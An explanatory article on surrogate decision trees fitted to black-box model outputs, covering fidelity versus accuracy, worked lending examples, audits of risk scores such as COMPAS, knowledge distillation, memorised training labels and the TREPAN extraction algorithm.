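# Surrogate decision trees fitted to a model's outputs: what they explain and what fidelity shows

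## What is a surrogate tree?

A surrogate tree is a small decision tree that an analyst fits to the outputs of another model, one too complex to read, to describe how that model behaves. The complex model might score loan applications or flag patients at risk of heart disease. Even if it does this well, nobody can inspect it to find which facts about an applicant led to a refusal. A decision tree with a handful of yes-or-no tests fits on a page. If the tree gives nearly the same answers as the complex model, we should be able to learn something about the model by reading the tree. How much we learn depends on what the tree and the model have in common beyond their answers.

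### Models that nobody can read

These models mostly come from supervised learning, which starts from a set of past cases. Each case has an input x, which is a list of *features* such as income and number of missed payments, and a *true label* y, which is the recorded outcome, such as whether the borrower defaulted. A learning algorithm uses these pairs to build a function that predicts y from a new x. This function is called the fitted, or trained, model. The task is classification when y is a category and regression when y is a quantity, such as the size of an insurance claim. A classifier can return a *hard output*, which is the predicted class ("default"), or a *soft output*, which is a probability or score (a 0.7 chance of default).

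*Accuracy* is how often a model's predictions match the true labels. Analysts usually measure it on cases held back from the fitting because getting the training cases right is trivial, as Craven (1996) notes in *Extracting Comprehensible Models from Trained Neural Networks*.

Accurate models are often hard to interpret. In *Statistical Modeling*, the statistician Leo Breiman (2001) gave single decision trees an A+ for interpretability and a B for prediction, and random forests an F for interpretability and an A+ for prediction. A random forest is a collection of decision trees, often hundreds, each grown with some randomness. It predicts the class that the most trees predict. The gain in accuracy over a single tree varies by data set. On a data set of letters of the alphabet, a single tree got 12.4% of the test cases wrong and a forest 3.4%, while on a diabetes data set the error fell only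 from 25.3% to 24.2%.

A reader can understand any single tree in the forest, but the prediction depends on the votes of all the trees. To find out why a forest of 500 trees rejected an applicant, a reader would have to follow the applicant's path through all 500 and then work out which changes to the application would have reversed the majority vote. In *Random Forests*, Breiman called such a forest "impenetrable" to simple interpretation.

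A neural network consists of layers of simple units instead of paths to follow. Each unit multiplies its inputs by weights, adds the results and a constant, applies a fixed function to the sum, and passes the result to the next layer. A typical network in 1996 had hundreds or thousands of parameters (weights and constants), and today's largest have many billions. Craven considered the number of parameters only part of the difficulty. The effect of one feature can also depend on the values of others, so a higher income might raise the predicted risk for one applicant and lower it for another. And a concept that a person would recognise often corresponds to a pattern of activity across many units, each of which is also part of other patterns.

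Breiman advised getting an accurate predictor first and then working to understand it. A surrogate tree is one way to do the second step. The model being studied is called a *black box*, written f, because the analyst only gives it inputs and reads its outputs. Even a forest whose code is entirely public can be a black box in this sense.

### How a tree predicts, and how an algorithm grows one

A decision tree makes a prediction through a branching series of tests. The first test, at the root, checks one feature, such as whether an applicant missed any payments last year. The result of each test determines which branch to follow, leading either to another test or to a *leaf*, which gives the prediction. The tests along the path, together with their results, form the rule that applied to that case.

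Finding the best possible tree for a data set is computationally intractable in general, so practical algorithms are greedy. They choose the single test that best splits the current data, divide the data by that test, and repeat within each part without revising earlier choices. According to scikit-learn's *Decision Trees*, the guide to trees in a widely used Python library, such algorithms cannot guarantee the best tree overall.

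"Best" needs a measure, and a common one is *Gini impurity*. For a group of cases in which a proportion p_k belongs to class k, it is

$$G = \sum_k p_k (1 - p_k).$$

Gini impurity is the chance of mislabeling a case picked at random from a group if its label is drawn at random from the labels in that group. A group with only one class has impurity 0. With two classes, the maximum is 0.5, at an even mix. The algorithm scores each split by the average impurity of the two groups it produces, weighted by their sizes, and takes the split with the lowest score.

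Ten invented borrowers are enough to work through a split by hand.

| Borrower | Income (thousands) | Missed payments | True label |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 18 | 2 | defaulted |
| B | 22 | 0 | repaid |
| C | 25 | 3 | defaulted |
| D | 28 | 1 | defaulted |
| E | 31 | 0 | repaid |
| F | 36 | 2 | defaulted |
| G | 42 | 0 | repaid |
| H | 48 | 1 | repaid |
| I | 55 | 0 | repaid |
| J | 63 | 0 | repaid |

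Four of the ten defaulted, so the impurity before any split is 0.4 × 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.48. There are twelve possible splits, nine between neighbouring incomes and three between neighbouring counts of missed payments.

The best split on income falls between F and G, at 39 thousand. Six borrowers are below it, and four of them defaulted, so their impurity is 2 × (4/6) × (2/6) = 0.444. The four above it all repaid, so their impurity is 0. The weighted average is 0.6 × 0.444 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.267.

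Another candidate split is whether the borrower missed any payments. The five who missed none all repaid, so that group's impurity is 0. Of the five who missed at least one, four defaulted, so that group's impurity is 2 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.32. The weighted average is 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 0.32 = 0.16. No other candidate has a lower average, so this split goes at the root.

The group with no missed payments needs no further test and becomes a leaf that predicts "repaid". In the other group, the one exception is H, who has the highest income of the five. A second split, on income at 42 thousand, halfway between F and H, separates H from the rest. The tree is then complete, with two tests and three leaves.

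Splits rarely separate the classes this cleanly in real data, so analysts cap the depth of the tree (the number of tests on its longest path) or require a minimum number of cases in each leaf. A leaf with mixed classes then predicts the most common one. It can also give a soft output, which is the proportion of each class among the training cases in the leaf. If the tree above had stopped growing after its first split, the leaf for borrowers with missed payments would give a 0.8 probability of default.

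### Fitting the tree to the black box

The tree for the ten borrowers is a *label tree*, which means the algorithm fitted it to the true labels without using another model. We build a surrogate tree, written T, with the same algorithm but a different target column.

1. Take a set of inputs.
2. Give each one to the black box and record the output.
3. Fit a decision tree to these pairs, with the recorded outputs where the true labels would otherwise go.

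The Society of Actuaries' *Surrogate Models* gives much the same recipe for car insurance pricing, but counts training the black box as the first step. Each input the analyst gives to the black box is a *query*. Queries can be real cases or artificial ones that a program generates, and the distribution they come from is the *input distribution*, P. The tree describes the black box over P, so an analyst who draws queries from a different distribution may well get a different tree.

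Suppose the lender in the example uses a random forest whose outputs match the true labels for nine of the ten borrowers, but which wrongly predicts default for H. The target column now contains five defaults, which belong to exactly the five people who missed a payment. The first split leaves no impurity on either side, so the surrogate has a single test, which predicts default if the applicant missed any payment. The surrogate is wrong about H, as it should be, because it is meant to describe the forest and the forest is wrong about H.

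Scoring a surrogate therefore calls for a second measure beside accuracy. *Fidelity* is how closely the surrogate's outputs match the black box's outputs on a stated set of inputs. For hard outputs, Craven and Shavlik, in *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks*, took it to be the percentage of test cases on which the tree and the network give the same class. On the ten borrowers the one-test surrogate has a fidelity of 100% and an accuracy of 90%. (Ten cases, the same ten used for the fitting, would of course be a poor basis for either figure in practice.)

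*Stability*, a property of the extraction procedure as a whole, is how often repeating the procedure on the same black box yields the same tree. Extraction may be unstable because, according to the scikit-learn guide, small variations in the data can produce a completely different tree.

A surrogate can also be global or local. A global surrogate describes the whole model, across all of P. A local surrogate describes the model's behaviour in the surroundings of one input, for instance one refused applicant and others much like them. The case for going local, as *Understanding surrogate explanations* (2021) puts it, is that a small region of a complicated model is easier to imitate than the whole, so a simpler surrogate will do. The price is that the result holds only for that region. From here on, "surrogate tree" means a global one. (Older work uses the word "local" differently: for Craven,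 a local method is one that extracts separate rules for each unit of a neural network.)

Surrogate trees grew out of *rule extraction*, the attempt to restate a trained neural network as a set of if-then rules, which several groups took up in the late 1980s and early 1990s. Andrews, Diederich and Tickle (1995) reviewed this work in *Survey and critique of techniques for extracting rules*. Many of the early methods relied on a network's internal weights or on a special way of training it. Craven and Shavlik's algorithm TREPAN, also from 1995, only queried the network, so it could in principle work on any classifier. In 1996, Breiman and Shang followed with "born-again trees", which replace a forest with a single tree, and *Born-Again Tree Ensembles* (2020) takes this work further. Interest in explaining models of every type took off around 2015, according to the *Introduction* to Christoph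 Molnar's textbook *Interpretable Machine Learning*. Surrogate trees are now a routine function in standard software. R Documentation's *Decision tree surrogate model* describes one such function, which fits a tree of depth two by default, and cites Craven and Shavlik as its source.

### Behavioural and mechanistic faithfulness

A surrogate tree can be faithful to its black box in two senses. It has *behavioural faithfulness* if it gives the same outputs as the black box over the inputs that matter, and *mechanistic faithfulness* if it reaches its outputs from the same features as the black box, combined in the same way.

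A surrogate tree can match a model's outputs without using the same inputs as the model. In the lender's example, the tree tests for missed payments and matches the forest on all ten borrowers. But suppose the lender also records how many credit cards each borrower holds, and the five who missed a payment are also the only five with more than three cards. The forest could then have produced the same ten outputs from the number of cards alone. Comparing the tree and the forest on these ten borrowers would not reveal the difference. Testing them on an applicant with six cards and no missed payments would reveal it, because the forest would predict default and the tree would not.

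*Visual Exploration of Machine Learning Model Behavior with Hierarchical Surrogate Rule Sets* (2022) cautions that a surrogate remains a distinct model from the black box it imitates, and mentions attempts to measure "internal fidelity", which compare how much weight the two models give to each feature. Ordinary fidelity compares only outputs, so it is direct evidence of behavioural faithfulness, at least on inputs like those in the test. The main question about surrogate trees is whether it is also evidence of mechanistic faithfulness, and how strong, because people use the trees to learn about both behaviour and mechanism. A lender forecasting how many of next month's applicants the forest will turn down needs only matching outputs, but a regulator checking whether the forest relies on a forbidden feature also needs the tree to reflect how the forest reaches its decisions.

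## What changes when a tree is fitted to the model's outputs instead of the true labels?

A tree fitted to a black box's outputs instead of the true labels describes the behaviour of the black box f rather than outcomes in the world. Páez's *Understanding with Toy Surrogate Models in Machine Learning* similarly distinguishes surrogates from the simplified models used in science, because a surrogate's target is another model rather than a phenomenon in the world. Trees fitted to labels and surrogate trees are easy to confuse because an accurate black box gives outputs close to the labels, so the trees often look alike.

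### One thousand borrowers

A larger invented example shows where a tree fitted to the model's outputs differs from one fitted to the true labels. A lender has records of 1,000 borrowers with two yes-or-no features: whether the borrower has paid late, and whether the account is new. The black-box model predicts default exactly when the borrower has paid late.

| Group | Borrowers | Defaulted | Black box | Label tree | Surrogate |
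|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 500 | 50 (10%) | repay | repay | repay |
| New account only | 100 | 60 (60%) | repay | default | repay |
| Late payment only | 100 | 70 (70%) | default | default | default |
| Both | 300 | 240 (80%) | default | default | default |

The black box is right about 450 + 40 + 70 + 240 = 800 borrowers, an accuracy of 80%.

The algorithm first splits the label tree on late payment because this gives a lower weighted Gini impurity (0.319) than splitting on new account (0.342). Among the 600 borrowers who never paid late, 60% of those with new accounts defaulted, compared with 10% of the rest, so the algorithm splits that group again on new account. Splitting the late payers in the same way would lower the impurity a little but would change no prediction. The label tree correctly classifies 820 borrowers, or 82%. Its predictions match the black box's for everyone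 except the 100 borrowers in the second row, so the two agree on 90% of cases.

The surrogate's target column marks the 400 late payers, and no one else, as predicted defaults. One split on late payment leaves no impurity, so the algorithm stops. The surrogate has 100% fidelity to the model and 80% accuracy against the true labels.

The black box gives the same answer whether or not an account is new, but anyone who took the label tree for a description of the black box would conclude that a new account can get an applicant refused. The 90% agreement makes this error easy. The surrogate represents the black box correctly here, but it is a poor guide to borrowers because it puts the 100 people with new accounts in the same leaf as the 500 safe ones, although most of the 100 default. It copies this mistake from the black box, as the earlier surrogate did with borrower H, and the mistake can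 be detected only by checking the labels.

### Fidelity limits the difference in accuracy

Wherever T and f give the same class, they are either both right or both wrong. Only the inputs on which they disagree can make one more accurate than the other. In symbols,

$$\text{acc}(T) - \text{acc}(f) = P(T = y,\ f \neq y) - P(f = y,\ T \neq y).$$

Both terms on the right count only disagreements, and together they cannot exceed the total rate of disagreement, which is 1 minus the fidelity. Therefore

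$$|\text{acc}(T) - \text{acc}(f)| \leq 1 - \text{fidelity}.$$

The accuracies of any two classifiers can differ by at most the share of cases on which they disagree. The label tree and the black box disagree on 10% of the borrowers, so their accuracies can differ by at most ten percentage points. They differ by two, because the label tree classifies 60 of those 100 borrowers correctly and the black box classifies the other 40 correctly.

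A surrogate with 98% fidelity to a model that is 75% accurate must have an accuracy between 73% and 77%. Similar accuracy does not imply high fidelity, however. Two models can both be 80% accurate and still disagree on 40% of cases, if each is wrong about a different fifth of them. The accuracy range holds only if fidelity and accuracy are measured on the same inputs. Fidelity measured on artificial borrowers, who have no true labels, cannot be used to bound the surrogate's accuracy on real ones.

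The Society of Actuaries article warns that a surrogate "can only be as good as the black-box model". The bound doesn't support this, because it allows the surrogate to be more accurate than the model as well as less accurate. For example, a black box might follow the label tree's rule but also predict default for 30 of the 500 safe borrowers, because of quirks in how it handles unusual incomes. If 27 of those 30 repay, a tree too small to reproduce the quirks would have a fidelity of 97% and be 2.4 percentage points more accurate than the black box.

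Similarly, for numerical outputs, the root-mean-square errors of T and f against the true labels differ by at most the root-mean-square distance between T and f.

### Leaf values differ by the model's average error

The borrower example used hard outputs. Suppose the black box instead returns a score equal to the actual default rate in each borrower's group, which is 0.775 for those who have paid late and 0.183 for everyone else. An analyst can fit a regression tree to these scores, where each leaf's value is the mean score of the borrowers in it.

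If a label tree and a surrogate divide the inputs into the same leaves, their values in a leaf L with n cases differ by

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i \in L} f(x_i) - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i \in L} y_i = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i \in L} \big(f(x_i) - y_i\big),$$

which is the model's average error in that leaf. With one leaf for each of the four groups of borrowers, the values are as follows.

| Group | Value from scores | Value from labels | Difference |
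|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.183 | 0.100 | +0.083 |
| New account only | 0.183 | 0.600 | −0.417 |
| Late payment only | 0.775 | 0.700 | +0.075 |
| Both | 0.775 | 0.800 | −0.025 |

The black box underestimates the risk of the second group by 42 percentage points. With only two leaves, one for late payers and one for everyone else, both differences would be zero, because the large error on 100 borrowers cancels out the small opposite error on 500. The surrogate would have those two leaves, because the scores vary only with late payment. To find errors that come from a feature the model leaves out, an analyst has to take the leaves from the label tree or another source that uses the feature.

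*Distill-and-Compare* (Tan, Caruana and colleagues, 2017) turned this kind of subtraction into a method for auditors who cannot query the black box and have only a table of past cases with its scores and the true outcomes. The auditor fits one transparent model to the scores and another of the same type to the outcomes, using the same cases, then looks at where the two models differ. Tan and colleagues used additive models rather than trees because, they said, it is not obvious how to compare two trees. As the borrower example shows, two trees may not even share the same leaves. An additive model gives each feature (and, if wanted, each pair of features) its own curve and adds up the results, so an auditor can subtract one model from the other curve by curve. Where a score did not rise in line with the outcomes, they first rescaled it to put the two sets of curves on comparable scales.

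One of their data sets gives a real example similar to that of the borrower. The Chicago Police Department had released data behind a score that rated a person's risk of being involved in a shooting, as victim or offender. The data had 16 features, and the police said the score used eight of them. The model fitted to the scores gave weight to those eight and none to the others, which included race and sex. The model fitted to the outcomes did give weight to the others, so an auditor who had only that model would have concluded that the score used them, contrary to the police's account.

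The results for COMPAS, a proprietary score for the risk of reoffending, were harder to interpret. The model fitted to the scores and the model fitted to the outcomes agreed closely on the effect of prior offences, but the first gave African Americans a higher risk, and white defendants a lower one, than the second did. Tan and colleagues caution that the outcomes may themselves reflect past discrimination. They also found signs that the data lacked some of the features behind the score. None of their models, including random forests, predicted the score with a typical error below about two points on its ten-point scale. Cases whose scores were hard to reproduce also tended to have outcomes that were hard to predict, as one would expect if both depended on something unrecorded. Missing features do not invalidate a comparison of a group's average score with its average outcome, but they make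 it risky to attribute the difference to race, which could be a proxy for an input that the auditor cannot see.

### When both targets lead to the same tree

The leaf-value result implies that a model with no average error in any leaf gives the same leaf values as the labels. A stronger statement holds if f is the *true conditional mean*, meaning that f(x) is the average of y among all cases with input x. For default, this is the true probability of default given the features. Then for any tree T that depends only on x,

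$$E[(y - T(x))^2] = E[(y - f(x))^2] + E[(f(x) - T(x))^2].$$

This follows from splitting y − T into (y − f) + (f − T) and squaring. The cross term averages to zero, because y − f has mean zero at every x and f − T is fixed once x is known. The average of (y − f)² is *label noise*, the variation in outcomes among borrowers with identical features, and it is the same for every tree. So the tree with the smallest squared error against the labels also has the smallest squared error against f, and the same holds for each split made while growing the tree.

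A second black box, whose score is the true default rate in each of the four groups, illustrates this.

| Tree | Squared error against labels | Squared error against f |
|---|---|---|
| No split | 0.2436 | 0.1056 |
| Split on new account | 0.1710 | 0.0330 |
| Split on late payment | 0.1596 | 0.0216 |
| Split on both | 0.1380 | 0 |

The two columns differ by 0.1380 in every row, and late payment is the better first split in both. (For 0/1 labels, Gini impurity is exactly twice the squared error, so it ranks the splits in the same way.)

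These figures are for the whole population, and an algorithm would have them only with unlimited data. In a sample, the noise in the labels does not fully average out. Suppose the sample contains just 25 borrowers who have a new account and no late payment. If the true default rate is 60%, there is about a 15% chance that fewer than half of them defaulted, and the label tree would then predict the wrong class for this group. A tree fitted to the true rates would get the right value from a single such borrower.

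### Why a surrogate can be more accurate than a label tree

Most research on this effect concerns *knowledge distillation*, which means training a small model to imitate a large one so that the small one can be run with less compute. Distillation aims to produce an accurate small model, so it often uses the true labels as well. *A Statistical Perspective on Knowledge Distillation* (Fang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes the standard objective, in which one term penalises distance from the large model's probabilities and another penalises distance from the true labels. A surrogate tree needs to be fitted without the label term, because that term would pull the tree away from f where f is wrong.

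Menon, Rawat and colleagues (2021), in *A Statistical Perspective on Distillation*, proved a general version of the point about noise. The expected loss of any fixed predictor can be estimated from a sample using either the labels or the true class probabilities as targets. Both estimates are right on average, but the second has lower variance, except in special cases where the variances are equal. An algorithm that chooses among trees by estimated loss is then less likely to choose a bad one by chance if it uses the true probabilities.

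Real black boxes do not return the true probabilities, so a tree fitted to their outputs avoids some of the noise in the labels but inherits the black box's errors. Menon and colleagues derive an error bound with two parts. The first shrinks as the number of inputs grows, while the second depends on how far the black box's probabilities are from the true ones, so more queries do not reduce it. A surrogate will do better than a tree fitted to the labels when the noise it avoids matters more than the errors it inherits, which is most likely when there are few labelled cases and the black box is good.

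The fitted tree benefits from a black box with good probability estimates, and accuracy is an unreliable sign of those. In one experiment, Menon and colleagues distorted the true probabilities without moving any case across the 50% line. The resulting black boxes were all equally accurate, but the models fitted to their outputs became less accurate as the distortion grew. In another experiment, they grew black-box trees of various depths on 5,000 cases each and fitted a tree of depth four to each one's outputs. The best small trees came from black boxes of depth six, which also had the best probability estimates. Deeper black boxes fitted the noise in their own training data. The 2026 paper *SGD-Based Knowledge Distillation with Bayesian Teachers* reports a similar link between good probabilities and accurate fitted models in neural networks, which suggests that the effect does not depend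 on the type of model.

Another advantage of a surrogate is that the analyst can use the model to label as many inputs as the query budget allows. In *Approximation Trees*, Zhou, Zhou and Hooker (2018) trained a random forest on 1,000 simulated cases, then compared a five-level tree fitted to the true labels with a five-level surrogate fitted to the forest's probabilities on many thousands of generated inputs. Over 100 repetitions, the two trees had about the same average accuracy, but the surrogate's accuracy varied less from sample to sample. The true pattern in this simulation was almost a tree itself, so it was fairly easy to fit a tree to the labels.

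On real data the gain can be small too. In *Distilling Black-Box Travel Mode Choice Model for Behavioral Interpretation*, Zhao, Zhou and colleagues (2019) made the same comparison as Tan and colleagues, but with trees. They had 8,141 survey answers from 1,163 people at the University of Michigan about whether they would switch to an on-demand transit service. The black box, a model made of 500 boosted trees, predicted 86.6% of held-out answers correctly. A surrogate with at most ten leaves got 73.3%, and a tree fitted to the labels got 72.0%. The surrogate had been fitted to more rows, so Zhao and colleagues refitted the label tree on the same rows, which raised its accuracy to 72.3%. Always predicting "no switch" would have scored about 65%. Craven and Shavlik had earlier reported that TREPAN's trees were more accurate than trees fitted to the labels.

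The two trees in the transit study also suggested different policies. The label tree predicted that only bus riders with a long cycling time and a journey with few transfers would switch. The surrogate had the same rule for bus riders, but it also predicted that people who drove, walked or cycled would switch if cycling took over 12.5 minutes and the new service took under 16.5. Zhao and colleagues considered this the more useful finding for planners. But it describes the boosted trees, and the surrogate captured only about 30% of the variance in their predictions. The modest gain in accuracy does not show that the additional rule is right about travellers.

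### When the surrogate does worse than a fit to the labels

*Faithful to What?* (Eshbaugh, 2025) gives examples in which imitating a model lowers a surrogate's accuracy. The surrogates are linear models, not trees. Each experiment compares a neural network, a linear surrogate fitted to the network's outputs, and a linear baseline fitted to the labels. The scores are R², which is 1 minus the ratio of the mean squared error to the variance of the target. A perfect match scores 1, and always predicting the mean scores 0.

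As a check, Eshbaugh trained a network on a wavy curve, y = x sin(x) plus noise. The network reached an R² of 0.98 on the target, while the surrogate scored about zero both against the network and against the target, as a straight line should. The more telling case used data on medical insurance costs:

| Model | R² against the network | R² against true costs |
|---|---|---|
| Neural network | – | 0.87 |
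| Linear baseline, fitted to labels | – | 0.78 |
| Linear surrogate, fitted to the network | 0.92 | 0.67 |

So a surrogate with a fidelity of 0.92 predicted costs less well than the simple model that an analyst could have fitted without any network. A fidelity of 0.92 leaves 8% of the variance in the network's outputs unexplained. The square root of 0.08 is 0.28, so the typical distance between surrogate and network is over a quarter of the standard deviation of the network's outputs. The bound on root-mean-square errors easily allows a loss of accuracy this large.

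Eshbaugh attributes the loss to the nonlinear parts of what the network learned, which a linear surrogate cannot represent. That explains why the surrogate falls short of the network's 0.87, but not why it falls below the baseline's 0.78, since the baseline is also linear. The leaf-value result has a linear counterpart. If both linear models are fitted by least squares to the same cases, they differ by exactly the part of the network's error that a linear model can fit. If the R² values are taken at face value, that part would equal 0.11 of the variance in costs, out of a total network error of 0.13. A well-trained network would rarely leave so much error that a linear model could correct, so some of the gap may come from chance differences between the cases used for fitting and those used for scoring. The experiment shows that high fidelity and a poor fit to the labels can occur together,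 but it is weaker evidence about how often they do.

Eshbaugh's other data set was California house prices. Eshbaugh trained only on the middle 80% of areas by income and tested on that range and the two tails. The errors here are root-mean-square errors against true prices.

| Incomes | Fidelity (R²) | Network's error | Surrogate's error minus network's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Middle 80% | about 0.65 | 0.519 | +0.199 |
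| Lowest 10% | 0.289 | 0.548 | +0.128 |
| Highest 10% | about 0.65 | 0.927 | −0.086 |

Fidelity was nearly the same in the middle range and the top tenth. The surrogate predicted prices clearly worse than the network in the middle range but better in the top tenth, where the network's error had almost doubled. Fidelity limits how far apart the two models' errors can be, but it does not show which model is closer to the truth. In the lowest tenth, the surrogate followed the network far less closely than in the middle range, but its disadvantage in predicting prices was smaller.

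The same reasoning applies to surrogate trees because it relies only on the surrogate's target being f, but these figures would not carry over. A tree can represent nonlinear effects and interactions that a linear model cannot.

### Hard or soft outputs as the target

If the black box returns both a class and a score, the analyst has to choose which one the tree should reproduce. The class carries less information. For example, the black box whose scores are the true default rates of 0.10, 0.60, 0.70 and 0.80 classifies the first group as "repay" and the other three as "default". When a tree is fitted to these classes, late payment and new account are equally good splits at the root. Either split puts 400 predicted defaults on one side, and 500 predicted repayments with 100 predicted defaults on the other, so the impurities are equal and the software would choose by some arbitrary rule. A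 tree fitted to the scores splits on late payment, which gives a squared error of 0.0216, against 0.0330 for new account.

A hard label loses more information when there are more than two classes. Fang and colleagues give the example of a picture to which a model assigns a probability of 0.72 for cat, 0.20 for fox, 0.06 for dog and 0.02 for rabbit. The hard label is "cat", which leaves out that the picture also looks somewhat like a fox.

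Fitting a tree to soft outputs can make it worse at reproducing the model's decisions. A regression tree may use its few splits to separate scores of 0.80 from scores of 0.95, although both lead to refusal. Converting its leaf values back into classes can also introduce errors. Suppose 80% of the applicants in a leaf have a score of 0.55 and the rest have a score of 0.05. The mean is 0.45, so the leaf predicts "repay", but the black box predicts "default" for 80% of them. A tree fitted to the classes would predict "default" for this leaf.

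An analyst should normally fit the tree to the decisions to learn whom the lender refuses, and to the scores to learn how the model grades risk. The scale of the score also matters. *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model*, a 2026 paper, measures how far surrogates are from the model in log-odds, the logarithm of p/(1 − p). On this scale, the gap between probabilities of 0.01 and 0.02 is much larger than the gap between 0.50 and 0.51.

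### The trap of memorised labels

Everything so far assumes that the outputs in the target column show how f treats inputs in general, which may not hold if the analyst queries f on its own training data. A flexible model can fit its training data so closely that it returns the true label for every row. The surrogate's target column is then identical to the column of true labels, and the algorithm returns the label tree.

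Suppose the lender's black box also receives each borrower's exact income, which is different for all 1,000. It has memorised the outcome of every borrower in its training data, and for anyone else it predicts default exactly when the person has paid late. An analyst queries it on the 1,000 training rows and fits a tree to the outputs, using only the two yes-or-no features. Because the outputs on these rows match the true labels, the result is the label tree, including its split on new account. Although the analyst followed the surrogate procedure correctly, the tree describes the borrowers instead of the model.

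The problem is hard to see from the fidelity score. The tree matches the black box on 82% of the training rows, because the black box's outputs there are the same as the labels. It matches on 90% of 1,000 new applicants with the same mix of features, which looks like an improvement. Only a tree fitted to the black box's outputs for new applicants has the single split on late payment, and it matches the black box on all of them.

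Complete memorisation is an extreme case, but milder forms are common in flexible models, including forests of fully grown trees. Dao, Kamath and colleagues (2021), in *Knowledge Distillation as Semiparametric Inference*, analysed the problem for distillation. They proved that in the worst case the imitating model's error does not shrink to zero however much data there is, because the large model's outputs on its training rows need not resemble its outputs elsewhere. Their remedy is *cross-fitting*. The analyst divides the data into several parts, trains a separate copy of the large model for each part on all the other parts, and uses that copy to label the part it has not seen. In tests on credit data with a forest of 500 trees as the large model and smaller forests as imitators, cross-fitting improved the imitators by up to four percentage points of AUC. (AUC is the chance that a model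 ranks a randomly chosen positive case above a randomly chosen negative one.)

Cross-fitting doesn't suit a surrogate, because the target column would contain the outputs of several different models, none of which is the one the lender uses. It is better to query f itself on inputs that were not in its training data. The transit study did this only in part, since about 70% of the rows used to fit the surrogate had also been used to train the boosted trees. If the boosted trees had partly memorised the labels for those rows, the surrogate would have been more like the label tree than it should have been.

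To check whether the training rows are safe to use, an analyst can compare the black box's accuracy on them with its accuracy on held-back cases. If it is right on 99% of the training rows but only 80% of the held-back cases, it behaves very differently on the two, and the surrogate should not be fitted to its outputs on the training rows. This comparison requires labels for the held-back cases, but fitting the surrogate requires no labels, because the black box supplies the target. The inputs can therefore be recent applicants whose loan outcomes are not yet known, or artificial cases.

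## How is a tree extracted from a model that can be queried?

The simplest way to extract a tree is to query the black box on its own training inputs and fit a tree to the outputs with an ordinary greedy learner, such as CART or C4.5. This baseline takes a few lines of code, and researchers still use it. Apart from the risk that the black box has memorised its training labels, the main weakness is that little data is left for choosing splits lower in the tree.

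Each split divides the rows between two branches, and the learner chooses the next test in each branch using only the rows that reach it. If 1,000 borrowers divide evenly at every split, a node five levels down has about 31. These rows have no label noise, but there may be too few to show where f changes its answer. Suppose f refuses applicants at this node if they earn less than 30 thousand, and the nearest incomes in the data are 24 and 46 thousand. Any threshold between those two separates the refused from the accepted, and the learner takes the midpoint, 35. The tree then refuses people earning between 30 and 35 thousand, whom f accepts.

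The learner may also choose the wrong feature. Say eight rows reach a node, four refused and four accepted. An irrelevant yes-or-no feature, with both values equally likely, has a 1 in 128 chance of separating the two groups perfectly. With 50 such features, the chance that at least one does is about a third.

An analyst who can query f can reduce both problems by asking it about more applicants of the kind that reach the node.

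### TREPAN

Craven and Shavlik based TREPAN on this idea. The algorithm treats the network as an *oracle*, which returns a class for any input. Like the baseline, it first has the oracle relabel the training rows. It then grows the tree from a single leaf, replacing one leaf at a time with a test and two new leaves.

To decide which leaf to expand, TREPAN scores each leaf N by

$$\text{reach}(N) \times (1 - \text{fidelity}(N)),$$

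where reach is the estimated share of inputs that arrive at the leaf, and fidelity is measured on those inputs alone. The product is the share of all inputs that arrive at N and get the wrong class. A leaf that receives 40% of inputs and matches the network on 95% of them scores 0.02. One that receives only 10% but matches on 70% scores 0.03, so TREPAN expands it first. This is called best-first growth. The order would hardly matter if the tree could grow until it was finished, but TREPAN stops at a size limit that the user sets.

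Before choosing a test for a node, TREPAN makes sure that it has a minimum number of cases there. If the minimum is 1,000 and 40 training rows reach the node, it generates another 960 inputs and queries the network on them. Each generated input must pass all the tests on the path from the root to the node. TREPAN draws each feature separately from its *marginal distribution*, the distribution of that feature on its own, restricted to the values that the path allows. For a categorical feature, it uses the frequencies in the training data. For a continuous one, it picks a training value at random and adds noise drawn from a narrow bell curve.

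The tests can be more complex than those in an ordinary tree. An *m-of-n* test lists n conditions and is satisfied if at least m of them hold. A lender's tree might test whether at least two of these are true: the applicant has missed a payment, the account is new, the income is below 30 thousand. A tree with one condition per node would need five nodes to express the same rule. TREPAN starts with the best single condition, then tries adding others, with m either unchanged or raised by one, and keeps the changes that improve the split. It never uses the same feature in two m-of-n tests on one path because, as Craven explains, doing so could make it a hard logical problem to generate an input that satisfies every test on the path.

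A leaf is finished when TREPAN is confident that nearly all the inputs reaching it get the same class from the network. If every case so far has the same class, the algorithm keeps querying until it has seen

$$m_L = \frac{z_\alpha^2\,(1-\varepsilon)}{\varepsilon}$$

cases without an exception. Here ε is the share of exceptions that the user will tolerate, α is the accepted risk of being wrong about it, and z_α is the point that a standard normal variable exceeds with probability α. With both set to 0.05, as in the original tests, 52 cases are enough. A single exception keeps the leaf open for splitting.

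### What TREPAN achieved

Craven and Shavlik tested TREPAN on four data sets: heart disease in 303 patients, the party affiliation of 435 members of the US Congress, and two DNA analysis problems with 468 and 20,000 examples. TREPAN considered at least 1,000 cases per split and could use at most 15 tests. The figures are averages over repeated divisions into training and test cases.

| Data set | Network accuracy | C4.5 label tree accuracy | TREPAN accuracy | TREPAN fidelity | Tests in C4.5 tree | Tests in TREPAN tree |
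|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 84.5% | 71.0% | 81.8% | 94.1% | 17.5 | 11.8 |
| Promoters (DNA) | 90.6% | 84.4% | 87.6% | 85.7% | 11.2 | 9.2 |
| Protein coding (DNA) | 94.1% | 90.3% | 91.4% | 92.4% | 155.0 | 10.0 |
| Voting | 92.2% | 89.2% | 90.8% | 95.9% | 20.1 | 11.2 |

On the heart data, the tree trained on the labels was 13.5 points less accurate than the network, while the surrogate was only 2.7 points less accurate. On the promoter data, the surrogate oddly matched the true labels more often than it matched the network it was imitating. TREPAN's size advantage comes partly from counting each m-of-n test once, although it contains several conditions. Counting every condition makes the TREPAN tree for heart disease slightly larger than the C4.5 tree (20.8 against 17.5), but the TREPAN tree for protein coding is still far smaller (36 against 155).

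These data sets favour the method. Craven says he picked the problems in his thesis, including these four, because networks predict better than trees on them. If a label tree had already been as good as the network, a surrogate would have had no accuracy to gain. On a fifth problem, predicting stress in English words, a label tree with m-of-n tests was more accurate than TREPAN's tree (85.3% against 83.9%).

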